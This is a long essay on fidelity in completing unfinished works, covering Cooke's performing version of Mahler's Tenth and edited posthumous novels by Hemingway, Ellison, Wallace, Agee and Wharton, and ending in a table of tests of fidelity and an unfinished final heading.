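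After writing out the fair copy of a symphony, Mahler corrected the copy that went to the engraver, and he normally changed the scoring again after hearing the first performances. He died before anyone performed the Ninth or *Das Lied von der Erde*, so neither received this last revision. The Tenth never reached even the fair copy. Colin Matthews (2025), in *Tempo Relationships in the Adagio of Mahler's Tenth Symphony*, counts tempo markings to show how much Mahler usually left for that stage. The closing Adagio of the Ninth has 23, the Adagio of the Tenth has 7, and the whole manuscript of the Tenth has only 15.

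### From a radio talk to a full score

In 1924 Alma Mahler published a facsimile of much of the manuscript and asked the composer Ernst Krenek to prepare the first and third movements for performance. Most musicians thought that nobody could make the rest playable. Schoenberg, Berg, Webern and Shostakovich all declined to try.

The BBC broadcast all of Mahler's symphonies in 1960, the centenary of his birth. According to *Mahler's Tenth Symphony*, a chapter in *Musica et Artes* (2014), the producer Robert Simpson asked Cooke for a talk on the Tenth, since no orchestra could play it as it stood. Cooke began by making a neat copy of Mahler's draft, and was surprised to find that the music never broke off.

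Cooke then tidied Mahler's full score of the first movement, finished the orchestration of the third and orchestrated the fifth from the short score. The second and fourth movements needed more composing than he had time for, so he prepared only parts of them. He had little experience of writing for orchestra and relied on help from Berthold Goldschmidt, a German émigré composer, who conducted the broadcast on 19 December 1960. Listeners heard Cooke's talk and then nearly the whole symphony, with gaps in the second and fourth movements. Gramophone reports that Cooke told them this was an "orchestral realisation" of a "first, unrevised draft".

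To fill the breaks, Cooke had to add counterpoint, which he built from Mahler's own themes. Most of it went into the second half of the second movement. Goldschmidt conducted the first full performance at the Proms, the BBC's summer concerts in London, on 13 August 1964. By then Cooke had also used some of the more than 40 pages of unpublished sketches found in Alma Mahler's papers. Grigorian's *Mahler* credits the find to Felix Greissle, Schoenberg's son-in-law, and the Mahler biographer Henry-Louis de La Grange.

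Colin Matthews wrote to Cooke in 1963 to point out transcription errors. He and his brother soon joined the work, and the three met three or four times a year to go through about ten pages at a time. In the fast section of the finale, where the 1964 score had given the upper line to the violins almost throughout, they muted the strings, changed many bowed chords to plucked ones, added muted horns and divided the upper line between strings and wind. The revised score had its first performance in 1972 and appeared in print in 1976.

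According to Duggan, Cooke also removed some filling from the second movement that he had earlier thought necessary. Henry reports that the scholar Nancy Miller disliked two of the changes to this movement, the thinning of one melody and a new line for the second violins. Both versions contain Mahler's melody, so comparing them with his manuscript does not show which is the better guess at his scoring.

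Cooke estimated that the thematic line throughout and about 90 per cent of the counterpoint and harmony were "pure Mahler". The estimate leaves out the orchestration, which he called conjectural. In the last two movements he had so few hints to follow that he had to guess what Mahler would have written. His description of the score as a performing version of the draft therefore fits the notes much better than the orchestration.

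### Walter, Ratz and Adorno

The reports of Walter's view are second-hand. The Spectator's *A new recording throws fresh light on Mahler's puzzling Tenth Symphony* reports that he thought even the first movement should not be performed, and Dömling traces a similar report to Erwin Ratz, chief editor of the collected edition of Mahler's works. If they are right, Walter presumably believed that only the composer could decide when a work was ready for the public, a decision Mahler had not made about any part of the Tenth.

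In 1964 Ratz published the Adagio alone, with a preface promising a text free of all foreign additions and of the worst misreadings. He seems to have reasoned that an edition should contain only what the composer wrote, and that the other movements should stay in facsimile because only the Adagio could be printed on those terms and still be playable. Dömling, who admired Cooke's score, agrees that making the other movements playable goes well beyond editing. But that is a reason to label the result honestly, not to stop performances of it altogether, as Ratz wanted to do according to *Mahler's Tenth Symphony*. *Musica et Artes* repeats a report that he persuaded the musicologist Hans Wollschläger to abandon a version of his own, though La Grange disputes this.

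Ratz's principle is also hard to apply because Mahler did not always write what he meant. In bars 170 and 171 of the Adagio, the second violins have notes that clash sharply with their surroundings. Colin Matthews argues that Mahler copied a cello part into the violin line and overlooked the change of clef. Ratz left the notes alone. Dömling thinks the manuscript is unmistakable here and a copying error would be hard to explain. The evidence of a mistake is clearer in bar 74, where the draft full score has a B in the bass but Mahler's earlier sketches have a C sharp. All the published editions, including Cooke's, printed the B, and nobody seems to have questioned it until the conductor Justin Brown did in 1998.

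Cooke's ear was not always a better guide. In bars 187 to 193 he gave the second violins C sharps and told Colin Matthews that they simply "sounded better". Matthews has since concluded from the sketches that the notes are almost certainly C naturals, as Ratz printed them.

The philosopher Theodor Adorno, whom Duggan quotes, argued that anyone who grasped the scale of the Tenth ought to do without adaptations. He said that someone who understood a master's sketch for a painting would rather study it privately than hang it on the wall. His argument assumes that the right audience can complete the work in imagination, but few people can do that from four staves of music. The comparison with painting is also weak, because a gallery can hang a sketch as it is, while an orchestra cannot play a short score until someone has chosen the instruments.

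Christopher White's 2010 piano arrangement of the last four movements can come closer to what Adorno wanted, because it avoids inventing an orchestration. Jack Diether, an American enthusiast who had encouraged several people to work on the Tenth, cared more about letting audiences hear Mahler's music than about keeping them from hearing anything he didn't write.

### Mahler's habit of revising

A more serious objection applies even if Cooke copied the draft accurately. Mahler often revised his symphonies heavily between the draft and the fair copy, sometimes changing their structure, and he never made a fair copy of the Tenth. An accurate copy of the 1910 draft is therefore probably quite unlike the symphony he would have published, and a more careful editor would only preserve more of the decisions he would have reversed.

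We have good evidence of how Mahler revised his drafts. Ratz published the draft full score of the Ninth in 1971, so anyone can compare it with the fair copy. Colin Matthews finds that Mahler radically reworked the structure of the first movement between the two, as well as that of the Scherzo. The Ninth is therefore a counterexample to Duggan's claim that Mahler never altered the basic structure of a work once he had written a continuous short score. That claim also conflicts with Duggan's own statement that Mahler would have revised the form of the Tenth again and again.

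The Ninth shows that Mahler revised, and it could also show how much a performing version loses. Someone could prepare a score from the Ninth's draft alone and compare it with the fair copy. This would be a held-out test of Cooke's method, though it would be hard to find a qualified editor who did not already know the finished Ninth.

David Matthews expects that Mahler would only have refined the Adagio, but Colin suspects that he would have revised it substantially. The central climax reached its present form after at least three earlier attempts, and Colin doubts that Mahler had considered its effect on the whole movement when he wrote out the draft score. If Colin is right, Ratz's compromise fails, whereas Walter's position is severe but at least consistent, because anyone who rejects the other movements on the ground that Mahler would have changed them has the same reason to reject the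 Adagio.

Cooke never disputed that Mahler would have revised the Tenth, but he thought the draft was worth hearing anyway. He thought the music strong enough to survive a few uncertain notes and a conjectural orchestration. He also thought the Adagio alone gave a false idea of the symphony, much as the first movement and the Adagietto would give a false idea of the Fifth. In the whole draft he heard Mahler moving beyond the Ninth's preoccupation with death, which nobody could have learned from the Adagio.

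These are good answers to anyone who says that performing the draft is pointless or misleading, and they are strong reasons not to play the Adagio by itself. They do not show that the draft is close to the symphony Mahler would have finished, and Cooke did not claim that they did. But concertgoers hear something called Mahler's Tenth. David Matthews writes that he and his colleagues foresaw that the more Mahlerian they made the score sound, the more easily audiences would forget that it was only a draft. They thought the risk was worth taking.

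The risk was real. In *Rattle conducts Mahler's 10th from memory*, Lebrecht (2018) quotes the conductor Simon Rattle, the score's best-known champion, as saying that "we have every single bar" and that he gets angry when people say Mahler did not complete it. Rattle is right that the draft is continuous, apart from the bars marked *da capo*, but Cooke had told his first listeners that a continuous draft was not a completed symphony.

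### Why Alma Mahler changed her mind

Alma Mahler had agreed to a talk with musical illustrations. When she discovered what the BBC had actually broadcast, she forbade further performances, reportedly at Walter's prompting. Cooke kept working in private, according to MusicWeb International.

On 8 May 1963 Alma Mahler wrote to Cooke from New York, in a letter printed in the Mahler Foundation's *History Symphony No. 10*. The conductor Harold Byrns had visited her, read her Cooke's articles and shown her Cooke's score, which she called "equally authoritative". She then asked "to finally listen" to the BBC tape, which suggests that she had imposed the ban without hearing the music. The recording moved her so much that she asked Byrns to play it again, and she gave Cooke permission for performances anywhere in the world.

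The manuscript evidence had hardly changed. According to MusicWeb International, the additional sketches came to light only just before Alma Mahler's death in December 1964. Cooke's case for his score may have been new to her, and the people around her had changed. Walter had died in 1962, and Byrns now brought her the material. *Mahler's Tenth Symphony* adds that Diether, who had wanted a playable Tenth since the 1940s, helped play her the tape.

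She explained that she had heard the music. Dömling is sceptical, because one witness described her as deaf in her last years. If she heard little of the tape, the change of advisers probably mattered more than she admitted. I would not treat either explanation as strong evidence about the score, since a listener can be deeply moved by music that Mahler would have rewritten. As in other disputes where an heir controls a work, her consent decided what orchestras were allowed to play but did not settle the question of fidelity.

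### The opening of the finale in several versions

Listeners can easily hear how the versions differ at the start of the finale. Heavy drum strokes interrupt a line that climbs from the bottom of the orchestra, and then a solo flute enters with a long melody. Mahler specified the drum and the flute himself. He seems to have left no clear instruction about who plays the rising line, since the editors chose differently:

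- Cooke gives it to a solo tuba and leaves the flute melody largely to itself.
- Joe Wheeler, an English civil servant who began work on the Tenth in the early 1950s, gives it to all the double basses. He too leaves the flute alone.
- The American composer Remo Mazzetti, in his first version, gives it to a single double bass and adds counterpoint to the flute melody.

Duggan finds Cooke's tuba too Wagnerian and prefers Mazzetti's bass, but he thinks that the facsimile supports an unaccompanied flute.

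Even Cooke's small additions affect what people hear. Mahler marked each drum stroke with a single accent and asked for a completely damped drum. He was recalling a muffled stroke from a fireman's funeral he had watched from his hotel window in New York. Henry points out that the instruction *sempre ff*, "always very loud", is Cooke's, and that Rattle followed it in his first recording with overpoweringly loud strokes.

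Clinton Carpenter and Rudolf Barshai took more freedom throughout. Carpenter, an American who started before Wheeler and Cooke, thought the draft too bare for Mahler. He added new countermelodies and quotations from all the earlier symphonies, arguing that Mahler regularly quoted himself, and called the result a completion. Barshai, a conductor whose version dates from 2000, made the orchestration stronger and more emphatic. Duggan ranks Wheeler as the most conservative of the four editors he compares, followed by Cooke, Mazzetti and Carpenter.

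Wheeler added the least, yet critics disagree about whether his version sounds most like Mahler. The conductor Theodore Bloomfield called it the closest to the original but also the least imaginative. He thought its lean texture was nearer to Schoenberg than to Mahler, and found it full of misreadings. Mazzetti came to admire it after helping to prepare a performance in 1997. He thought that he and Cooke had imitated the Fifth, Sixth and Seventh symphonies, and that Carpenter had imitated the Ninth. In his view, only Wheeler had kept the spare textures of the part of the Tenth that Mahler orchestrated himself. Dömling, however, hears the influence of the Seventh and the Ninth in Cooke's score. Critics can agree that a version should sound like Mahler and still compare it with different symphonies.

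Cooke and Mazzetti differ more sharply over the repeat in the third movement. Cooke repeated the music literally because he thought that different orchestration would be "presumptuous", whereas Mazzetti varied it. Duggan supports Mazzetti in principle, because Mahler constantly varied his material, but dislikes the resulting scoring. The passage could be varied in many ways and no editor is likely to have found Mahler's, but Cooke's literal repeat at least lets listeners hear where the evidence stops.

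### Conductors who played only the Adagio

David Matthews believes that hearing the whole symphony effectively silenced the purists, but many eminent conductors remained unconvinced. The Mahler Foundation lists Leonard Bernstein, Pierre Boulez, Rafael Kubelík, Claudio Abbado, Gennady Rozhdestvensky and Michael Tilson Thomas among those who performed and recorded only the Adagio, because they regarded it as the only movement Mahler had completed. According to Duggan, Bernstein had a further reason: he believed Mahler could not have finished the Tenth even if he had lived, because he had said everything in the Ninth. That view is hard to reconcile with Mahler's continuous draft of all five movements.

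Mahler did not complete the Adagio either, but an orchestra can play it with very few additions, so stopping there is reasonable if the aim is to hear only what Mahler wrote. Henry observes that many of the musicians who stop there happily perform Süssmayr's version of Mozart's Requiem, whose final movements contain much less of Mozart's work than Cooke's Tenth does of Mahler's.

Performing the Adagio alone may also change how conductors play it. Henry argues that they try to get a whole symphony's worth of emotion out of it. Colin Matthews thinks that most of them take the opening viola theme far too slowly, and notes that no conductor drags it when it returns on the horns in the finale. The conductor Andrew Davis told Matthews in 2023 that many colleagues had come to treat the movement like a slow movement by Bruckner because it had long been played on its own.

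Cooke's version nevertheless became the one orchestras usually play. Conductors such as Eugene Ormandy, Kurt Sanderling, Riccardo Chailly and Rattle took it up, with the widow's permission and, from 1976, a printed score that showed which notes were Cooke's. Nobody had refuted the argument from Mahler's revisions. In a review of Mazzetti's second version, Gramophone said there should always be room for rival editions, if only to remind listeners that Cooke's is not pure Mahler.

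## Whose novel is it when an editor assembled it?

Cooke let readers compare his work on Mahler's Tenth with the composer's draft, but publishers of unfinished novels have seldom done the same. By the 1980s, when the first of the novels below appeared, scholars had a detailed theory of how to make choices on an author's behalf, but they had developed it for finished works, and it helps much less with unfinished ones.

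### The principle of final intention

In "The Rationale of Copy-Text", the English bibliographer W. W. Greg considered works that survive in several versions, some with the author's corrections and most with printers' mistakes. He advised editors to choose one version as a base, the copy-text, and to follow it except where they have good reason to prefer another reading. In an essay that Greetham and Hill (1987) printed in *TEXT*, Hans Walter Gabler, who edited James Joyce's *Ulysses*, treats this rule as practical advice for when the documents disagree.

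*Intentionalism* credits Fredson Bowers with founding the school of editing that looks for the author's intention, and names G. Thomas Tanselle as its best representative today. Tanselle wrote in 1976 that editors broadly agree on their goal, which is "to discover exactly what an author wrote" and to settle "what form of his work he wished the public to have". If an author changed a word for the second edition, an editor of this school prints the new word. This makes sense because a final version is often more carefully considered than an early one, as Price (2007) notes in *intentionality*.

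All this depends on the author having decided something. Gabler points out that authors are free to go on revising until they publish a work or otherwise let go of it, and that even then they have settled only one version. Someone who dies in the middle of a novel leaves a latest draft, but may not have been satisfied with it. The principle can still settle small points, such as which adjective to print when the author crossed out one and wrote another above it, but not the order of chapters the author never arranged. An editor who appeals to intention there is predicting a decision that nobody made, so the book can at best be faithful to what the author would have written.

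Jerome McGann objected to the principle on broader grounds. In *A Critique of Modern Textual Criticism* (1983), he argued that publishers, editors and printers help authors shape literary works, and that a work's authority comes from this collaboration rather than from the author's private wishes. On this view, an editor's contribution to a novel is normal. Maxwell Perkins worked with Hemingway on *A Farewell to Arms*, and it is still considered Hemingway's novel.

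But Hemingway could refuse Perkins's suggestions. In a note that Peacock quotes, David Foster Wallace replied to Michael Pietsch, who had proposed cuts to *Infinite Jest*, that he could supply "5,000 words of theoretico–structural arguments" for keeping one passage. Dead authors cannot argue, so an editor working on their drafts lacks the exchange that makes McGann's case persuasive. McGann and Tanselle also both give considerable weight to the act of publication, as Gabler observes, so a draft that the author never published is awkward for either theory.

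Gabler wanted editors to stop trying to fulfil an author's intention and to treat it as "a textual force to be studied". His *Ulysses* sets out the successive layers of Joyce's revisions and adds a continuous reading text, which he admits owes its stability to the editor. Some German editors would leave out the reading text, which Gabler thinks is defensible when the aim is to edit a manuscript as a manuscript. For an unfinished novel this would be the most honest choice, but few people would read the result, and publishers want readers.

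### Hemingway's *The Garden of Eden*

Hemingway began *The Garden of Eden* in 1946. The Los Angeles Times (1986), relying on Carlos Baker's biography, reports that he wrote about 1,000 manuscript pages in roughly two years. According to Time, he told the critic Maxwell Geismar in 1947 that the book was "getting very big" but that he occasionally cut it heavily. He died in 1961 without finishing it.

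Hemingway left three manuscripts of *The Garden of Eden*, the shortest about 400 pages and the longest about 1,500. The biographer Kenneth Lynn considered them "irreconcilable" in plot and subject. Other writers give larger totals. Gutkin, in *Hemingway, The Garden of Eden, and Authenticity*, says the manuscript grew to more than 2,000 pages. A letter writer in The New York Review of Books, who admits to not having read it, puts it at 2,400. Some writers probably counted only the longest draft, and others all the drafts together.

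Mary Hemingway gave the material to the publisher Charles Scribner Jr. soon after her husband's death. The Los Angeles Times' *A New Hemingway Novel to Arrive* reports that no editor, including Scribner, could get it into manageable shape until Tom Jenks, a 35-year-old editor, took it on in the summer of 1985. His version has 247 pages. Biblioklept's *The Garden of Eden, Ernest Hemingway's Tale of Doomed Polyamory* quotes a review in which the novelist E. L. Doctorow compared its 30 chapters and roughly 70,000 words with a revised manuscript of 48 chapters and 200,000 words.

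The published novel follows a newly married couple, Catherine and David Bourne, in the south of France. Catherine cuts her hair like David's and has him dye his so that they look like twins. In the manuscript, a second American couple, Nick and Barbara Sheldon, try similar experiments in Paris. Jenks removed the Sheldons because he did not believe Hemingway had integrated their story into the main one.

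An editor who has to produce a readable novel has good reason to cut the Sheldons if they are poorly integrated into the story. That is much weaker evidence of what Hemingway intended, because any unfinished book has parts that the author has not yet integrated. He might have dropped the Sheldons, or he might have spent another year connecting them to the Bournes. The cut also affects how readers understand the Bournes. When two marriages go through the same experiment, the book seems to be about marriage or desire in general, whereas with one marriage it is easier to read the experiment as a symptom of Catherine's troubled character.

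None of this was clear to people who bought the novel in 1986. Scribner's said in a note at the front that it had made "some cuts" and routine corrections, with a few small interpolations for clarity, and that "in every significant respect the work is all the author's". *Protecting the Hemingway Myth* (1996) estimates the cut at about 130,000 words and agrees with Doctorow that "some cuts" is disingenuous. Barbara Probst Solomon wrote in *The New Republic* that "in almost no significant respect is this book the author's". Bendixen, in *Restoring the Hemingway Image*, knew about the three manuscripts and the note, and still felt that Hemingway would have been proud of the novel.

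Scribner's could defend the note on a narrow reading, since nearly all the words were Hemingway's. But the claim covered "every significant respect", and the choice of what to leave out is surely significant when a novel loses two-thirds of its length. The Los Angeles Times reviewer complained, more practically, that ordinary readers deserved an introduction telling them what they were reading.

Jenks tried to decide as Hemingway would have, and spoke of following the "law of an ancient god". Cook (2016), in *'The Only Thing That Matters'*, tried to check this claim by comparing Jenks's editing with how Hemingway and Perkins edited *A Farewell to Arms*. Cook found that Hemingway kept revising until publication but did most of his editing during the first writing. Cutting two-thirds of a manuscript afterwards, as Jenks did, was therefore unlike Hemingway's usual practice, and Cook concludes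 that Jenks's text does not present the novel as Hemingway intended.

The comparison is sensible, though it rests on one novel from the 1920s, which Hemingway finished. He never finished *The Garden of Eden*, so his usual method may not have worked for it, and a drastic cut might have been the only way for him to complete it too. Cook's evidence counts against Jenks's claim to have worked as Hemingway did, but it cannot show what Hemingway would have done with this manuscript.

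Scholars can now follow Jenks's editing in detail. *"The Law of an Ancient God" and the Editing of Hemingway's Garden* (Nesmith, 2001) lists the changes in the final edited typescript. According to the review *Reading Hemingway's The Garden of Eden* (2023), Eby's commentary on the novel takes readers through Hemingway's original pages so that they can assess the cuts. Cook and several other scholars want the manuscript itself published, and Cook says Jenks does too.

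### Ellison's *Juneteenth*

Ralph Ellison published *Invisible Man* in 1952, began a second novel in the mid-1950s and was still writing it in the 1990s. Sherazi (2015), in *Posthumous Afterlives*, draws on Ellison's papers in the Library of Congress. Ellison died in 1994 and left no instructions about the book, beyond wanting his papers to go to the library. His widow, Fanny, chose John Callahan, a friend and a scholar of African American literature, as literary executor. Callahan expected a nearly finished manuscript but found stacks of paper and several filing cabinets, holding thousands of drafts and handwritten notes.

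Ellison had planned three Books around the shooting of Adam Sunraider, a race-baiting senator, in about 1955. Sunraider's white mother abandoned him at birth, his father was probably black, and a black preacher, A. Z. Hickman, brought him up to perform at revival meetings. The three Books tell the story in quite different ways:

- Book I has a white reporter, Welborn McIntyre, as its narrator. He sees the shooting and investigates it.
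- Book II takes place mainly at the senator's hospital bedside, where he and Hickman remember the past together.
- Book III goes back to the time before the shooting. It follows Hickman through Washington, Georgia and Oklahoma as he tries to uncover the plot.

Callahan spent five years on *Juneteenth* (1999), a book of about 350 pages taken mostly from a 1972 typescript of Book II. His stated aim was to arrange scenes that Ellison had often revised, and sometimes reconceived, in "their most probable development and progression". This is more careful than Jenks's formula because it presents the result as only probable. But judging what is probable takes evidence, and Ellison left almost no record of the order in which he wrote his drafts. The library has arranged them by episode instead. An editor who wants to print Ellison's last version of a scene may not be able to tell which version that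 is.

The typescript Callahan relied on was more than twenty years old when Ellison died. Choosing it gave Callahan a fairly continuous story, but he could no longer claim to print the latest state of the whole novel. Most readers would probably accept this tradeoff, but it is hard to reconcile with the principle of final intention.

Critics disagreed about the result. Henry Louis Gates Jr. praised its "untutored eloquence", while Louis Menand compared it to Frankenstein's monster. The Village Voice's *The Executor's Song* called the claim that this was Ellison's novel fraudulent and said that Callahan should have published the whole manuscript. Yet its reviewer admired individual scenes and suspected that Ellison would have cut some of the best writing from a final draft. None of these critics could check Callahan's choices against the papers for the second novel, which became available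 to the public only in 2010. They were judging whether it read like a finished book and whether they trusted Callahan.

Sherazi thinks the dispute starts from a mistaken assumption. Callahan wrote of Ellison's "ultimate failure" to complete the manuscript, and many critics have tried to explain that failure. Sherazi would rather read the published versions and the archive together as an "unbound novel" with several forms and no single correct one. This is an attractive way to read Ellison, but it doesn't show that he wanted the book to stay open, and he apparently considered publishing it in three volumes. It also doesn't help an editor decide how the book should begin.

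### Wallace's *The Pale King*

Michael Pietsch had edited *Infinite Jest* with Wallace, so he had a better claim than Jenks or Callahan to know how his author worked. After Wallace's suicide in 2008, Pietsch collected the material for *The Pale King*, a novel set in a US tax office. The Bangor Daily News reports that he filled a duffel bag and two shopping sacks with hard drives, binders, notebooks, floppy disks and loose pages. The material did not establish the order of the chapters or show how, or whether, Wallace wanted the plot to develop. Pietsch wrote that Wallace "was still exploring the world he had made".

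He described his rule as "You either cut out a passage or you let it stand." He said he did not feel at liberty to change Wallace's words when Wallace was not there to respond. The 547-page book came out in 2011 with the subtitle *An Unfinished Novel*, whereas the note in *The Garden of Eden* had played down that book's unfinished state.

Pietsch had followed the same rule in the 1980s, when he helped cut Hemingway's bullfighting book *The Dangerous Summer* from more than 100,000 words to about 75,000. With Wallace he kept as much as he could. The rule fits both books because it protects the author's wording and leaves the editor free to decide how much to print. But it does not cover the order of the material, which Wallace had not supplied.

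Readers therefore cannot tell whose decisions they are reacting to. Benjamin Alsup, reviewing the novel in *Esquire*, complained of false starts, dead ends and characters who appear without introduction, though he also called it one of the loveliest books he had ever read. Wallace wrote deliberately disjointed fiction, so he may have wanted some of those effects. Others may come from chapters he never wrote, or from the order in which Pietsch arranged the chapters.

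Pietsch's friendship with Wallace made readers more willing to trust him, but its value as evidence is less clear. According to an argument recorded in the Lexicon of Scholarly Editing, intention cannot be an editor's main criterion if the editor knows it only through artistic intuition or through personal closeness to the author, such as Max Brod's friendship with Franz Kafka, whose work he edited. An editor who relies on that kind of knowledge replaces a question about documents with one about psychology, and nobody else can check the answer. Pietsch seems to have accepted this in practice, since he used his closeness to Wallace as a reason for changing less.

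### One set of drafts, two books

Two editors of the same drafts can produce strikingly different books. Three American authors left drafts that publishers have issued in two versions.

| Drafts | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Ellison's second novel | *Juneteenth* (1999), edited by Callahan: about 350 pages, mostly from Book II | *Three Days Before the Shooting* (2010), edited by Callahan and Adam Bradley: about 1,100 pages, with drafts of all three Books and editors' notes |
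| Hemingway's African book, which he abandoned in the 1950s | *True at First Light* (1999), edited by his son Patrick: less than half the original length | *Under Kilimanjaro* (2005), edited by Hemingway scholars: a much fuller text |
| James Agee's *A Death in the Family*, nearly finished when he died in 1955 | The 1957 edition by David McDowell: a story that moves between past and present, with a new opening | The 2007 edition by Michael Lofaro, who went back to Agee's manuscript |

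The Ellison pair differs most in length, which also changes the kind of story each book tells. In *Three Days Before the Shooting*, readers first learn of the attack from McIntyre, a reporter who tries to find out who was behind it, and later follow Hickman's attempt to prevent it. *Juneteenth* drops the reporter's investigation, and the shooting mainly gives an old man and his foster son a reason to talk. Wyatt (2025), in *Afterlife*, treats the longer book as superseding the shorter one. But most people who want to read a novel by Ellison will find *Juneteenth* easier, and it leaves out most of what he wrote for the project.

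Callahan worked on both Ellison books, so their differences cannot come from two people's conflicting ideas about what Ellison wanted. Working from the same archive, and presumably with much the same view of the author, he prepared *Juneteenth* for general readers and *Three Days*, which is three times as long, for scholars. We may likewise learn little about an author from a disagreement between two editors, unless they were trying to make the same kind of book.

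The two editions of *A Death in the Family* are a better example of two editors disagreeing over what the author meant. Lofaro compared the 1957 text with the manuscript and concluded that it was nothing like what Agee had written. McDowell had moved, deleted and altered chapters, and added a lighter opening. Lofaro suggests that McDowell found the manuscript old-fashioned, wanted something more modernist that would sell, and was also concerned for Agee's widow and children. Lofaro had his own edition to justify, but anyone can check his claim about the chapter order against the manuscript. McDowell's motives are harder to establish. By the time Lofaro's edition appeared, readers had admired the 1957 version, whose structure was partly McDowell's, for fifty years. It had won a Pulitzer Prize and a place on *Time*'s list of the century's best English-language novels.

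The two editors produced different novels even though Agee had almost finished the book, which left them far more of his own structure to follow than Pietsch had with *The Pale King*.

Hemingway's memoir *A Moveable Feast* is a smaller example of this. The 2009 edition altered every sketch in the 1964 text, some only slightly, and reordered them. In *Posthumous Publications*, Trogdon considers Hemingway's posthumous books as a group to be unreliable guides to what he intended, and calls for a systematic plan to restore them.

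### A novel that needed new prose

Jenks, Callahan and Pietsch selected and arranged existing text and wrote little or nothing of their own. Completing Edith Wharton's *The Buccaneers* required someone to write new chapters. Wharton died in 1937 before finishing the novel, but she left a synopsis of the whole plot. *Against death* (2023) lists one edition from 1938 and two from 1993. The 1938 edition printed the unfinished text with the synopsis. Marion Mainwaring wrote the missing chapters and published her completion in 1993.

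According to the synopsis, the young Duchess of Tintagel leaves her husband for Guy Thwarte. Her former governess, Laura Testvalley, helps the lovers and thereby loses her own chance to marry Guy's father. Mainwaring therefore had an ending in the author's own words, which Pietsch lacked. A reader can check whether Mainwaring kept to these events. But the synopsis contains almost nothing about the things people read Wharton for: how she would have written the scenes, how long she would have spent on each, and how much sympathy she would have shown the deserted duke.

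Wharton might also have departed from her synopsis, as Mozart and Mahler did from their sketches and drafts, and given the governess a better fate. Mainwaring's book is still easier to judge than Jenks's in one respect, because readers who know where Wharton stopped can be suspicious of everything after that point. *The Garden of Eden* has no such point, since Hemingway wrote nearly all the sentences.

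### Joan Didion's objection

When Hemingway's publisher announced *True at First Light* in 1998, the novelist and essayist Joan Didion responded in *The New Yorker* with "Last Words". Mary Hemingway had said that she would publish her husband's work as he left it, apart from punctuation and obviously overlooked words such as "and" and "but". Didion answered that Hemingway cared about both. She also argued that he had not considered the work ready, writing, "You think something is in shape to be published or you don't."

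Didion's objection goes further than Solomon's complaint about *The Garden of Eden*. Solomon thought Scribner's had published the wrong book, a mistake that a better editor could in principle correct. On Didion's view, even a perfect transcription would be unfaithful, because Hemingway's intentions included withholding the work. Bruno Walter had reportedly taken much the same position on Mahler's Tenth. Didion also argued that the posthumous books were a marketable product, different in kind from the books Hemingway had published himself, and that they tended to obscure those earlier books.

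Didion had applied the same standard to a novel she was defending. The Saturday Evening Post's *Words Left Behind* relates that a professor at a dinner in Berkeley once cited F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Last Tycoon* as proof that Fitzgerald had no talent. Didion replied that the book was unfinished, so nobody could judge it without knowing how he might have finished it.

Editors and heirs have mostly replied that the books are worth having. Before *The Garden of Eden* appeared, Scribner said it would stand "on an equal footing" with Hemingway's other novels, and Hemingway's son Jack praised the writing. Pietsch says readers want the voice of a writer they love "any way they can get it". Vladimir Nabokov's son Dmitri, who did not want to be a "literary arsonist", published *The Original of Laura* against his father's instructions. The most common example is Brod, who published *The Trial* and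 *The Castle* after Kafka had asked him to burn everything unread. Gerald Howard, an editor who worked with Wallace early in his career, says twentieth-century literature would have been poorer and quite different if Brod had obeyed.

Howard is surely right about Kafka, but he answers Didion's objection about fidelity with a point about the books' value. Brod was plainly unfaithful to Kafka's instruction, even if readers are grateful. Howard judges a posthumous book by whether it "adds to the writer's legacy". An editor could pass that test by improving the manuscript until it no longer resembled the author's work, as may have happened with *A Death in the Family*.

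A stronger reply would be that authors' attitudes differ and that Didion generalised from Hemingway. Peacock thinks Wallace clearly wanted *The Pale King* in print. If so, publishing it respected his wishes, though he had presumably wanted to publish a finished novel. Miller, in *Hemingway's Posthumous Fiction*, accepts that Hemingway's widow could have published responsibly by following the principles she had announced, and blames the damage to his reputation on later violations of them. If Miller is right, Didion's case against the Hemingway books is strong but does not extend to every unfinished manuscript.

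In April 2025, more than three years after Didion's death, Knopf published *Notes to John*, a selection from the journal she kept about her therapy. Some people defended the decision by arguing that she knew publishing well and would not have left the journal behind if she had minded people reading it. Didion did not accept that reasoning in Hemingway's case. He also knew publishing well, but she did not treat his leaving behind all the drafts of *The Garden of Eden* as consent to publish them.

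## Which tests of fidelity were used, and what ended the disputes?

People who argued about the Requiem, Mahler's Tenth and the unfinished novels mostly relied on six tests of fidelity, though few of them compared the tests. Several can show that a completion is wrong, but only documents can confirm any part of it.

| Test | What it can rule out | What it can confirm | Where it misled or conflicted |
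|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in the author's hand | A false claim about who wrote the surviving notes or words | What the author had written by a certain date | Mahler's *da capo* in the Tenth calls for a more literal repeat than any in his other symphonies |
| Absence of errors the author did not make | The author as the source of a faulty bar | Very little, since a skilled imitator avoids the same errors | Maunder counted hidden octaves against Süssmayr, but Mozart's own Introit has hidden fifths or octaves |
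| Likeness to the author's late style | A passage in a plainly different manner | That the author could have written something like it | Mazzetti admired the spare textures of Wheeler's Tenth as Mahler's own, while Bloomfield thought them nearer to Schoenberg |
| Fit with the plan of the whole | An ending or order that contradicts a plan the author recorded | Which events or themes the author meant to include at the time | Berg's plan for *Lulu* shows which music returns, but one scholar took it to mean that the same instruments return too |
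| Personal closeness of the completer | A rumour that the friend was in a position to contradict | Lost material or spoken instructions, if other evidence supports the friend | Eybler and Süssmayr both knew Mozart and wrote different instrumental parts for the same draft |
| Long acceptance by audiences | Almost nothing | That the version works in performance | For two centuries, soloists played a version of Mozart's Clarinet Concerto that contains notes he did not write |

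Mozart wrote his clarinet concerto for the basset clarinet, which has extra low notes, but his autograph is lost. After his death someone adapted the solo part for a higher instrument, and audiences came to know that version. Andrews asks how much two hundred years of such performances should count now that clarinettists can buy modern copies of the basset clarinet. They should not count as evidence of fidelity to what Mozart wrote, because audiences had nothing else to compare the adaptation with.

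Long acceptance of a completion also affects the test of likeness. Andrews argues in *Coda* that listeners' idea of what a work by Mozart "is" comes partly from later performances. Someone who grew up with Süssmayr's Requiem may therefore find a new completion unlike Mozart because it differs from Süssmayr's.

Closeness to a composer can preserve music that no document records. Pappenheim (1997), in *Unfinished business*, mentions that Glazunov wrote down the overture to Borodin's opera *Prince Igor* from memory after Borodin's death. If he remembered it well, their friendship saved the piece, but listeners have only his word that he did. Closeness is weaker evidence of fidelity when the friend is composing rather than remembering. Andrews thinks a version of Mozart's Requiem with Eybler's instrumental parts would be just as authentic to its time as one with Süssmayr's, but that neither would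 be authentic Mozart.

### Why it is easier to exclude than to confirm

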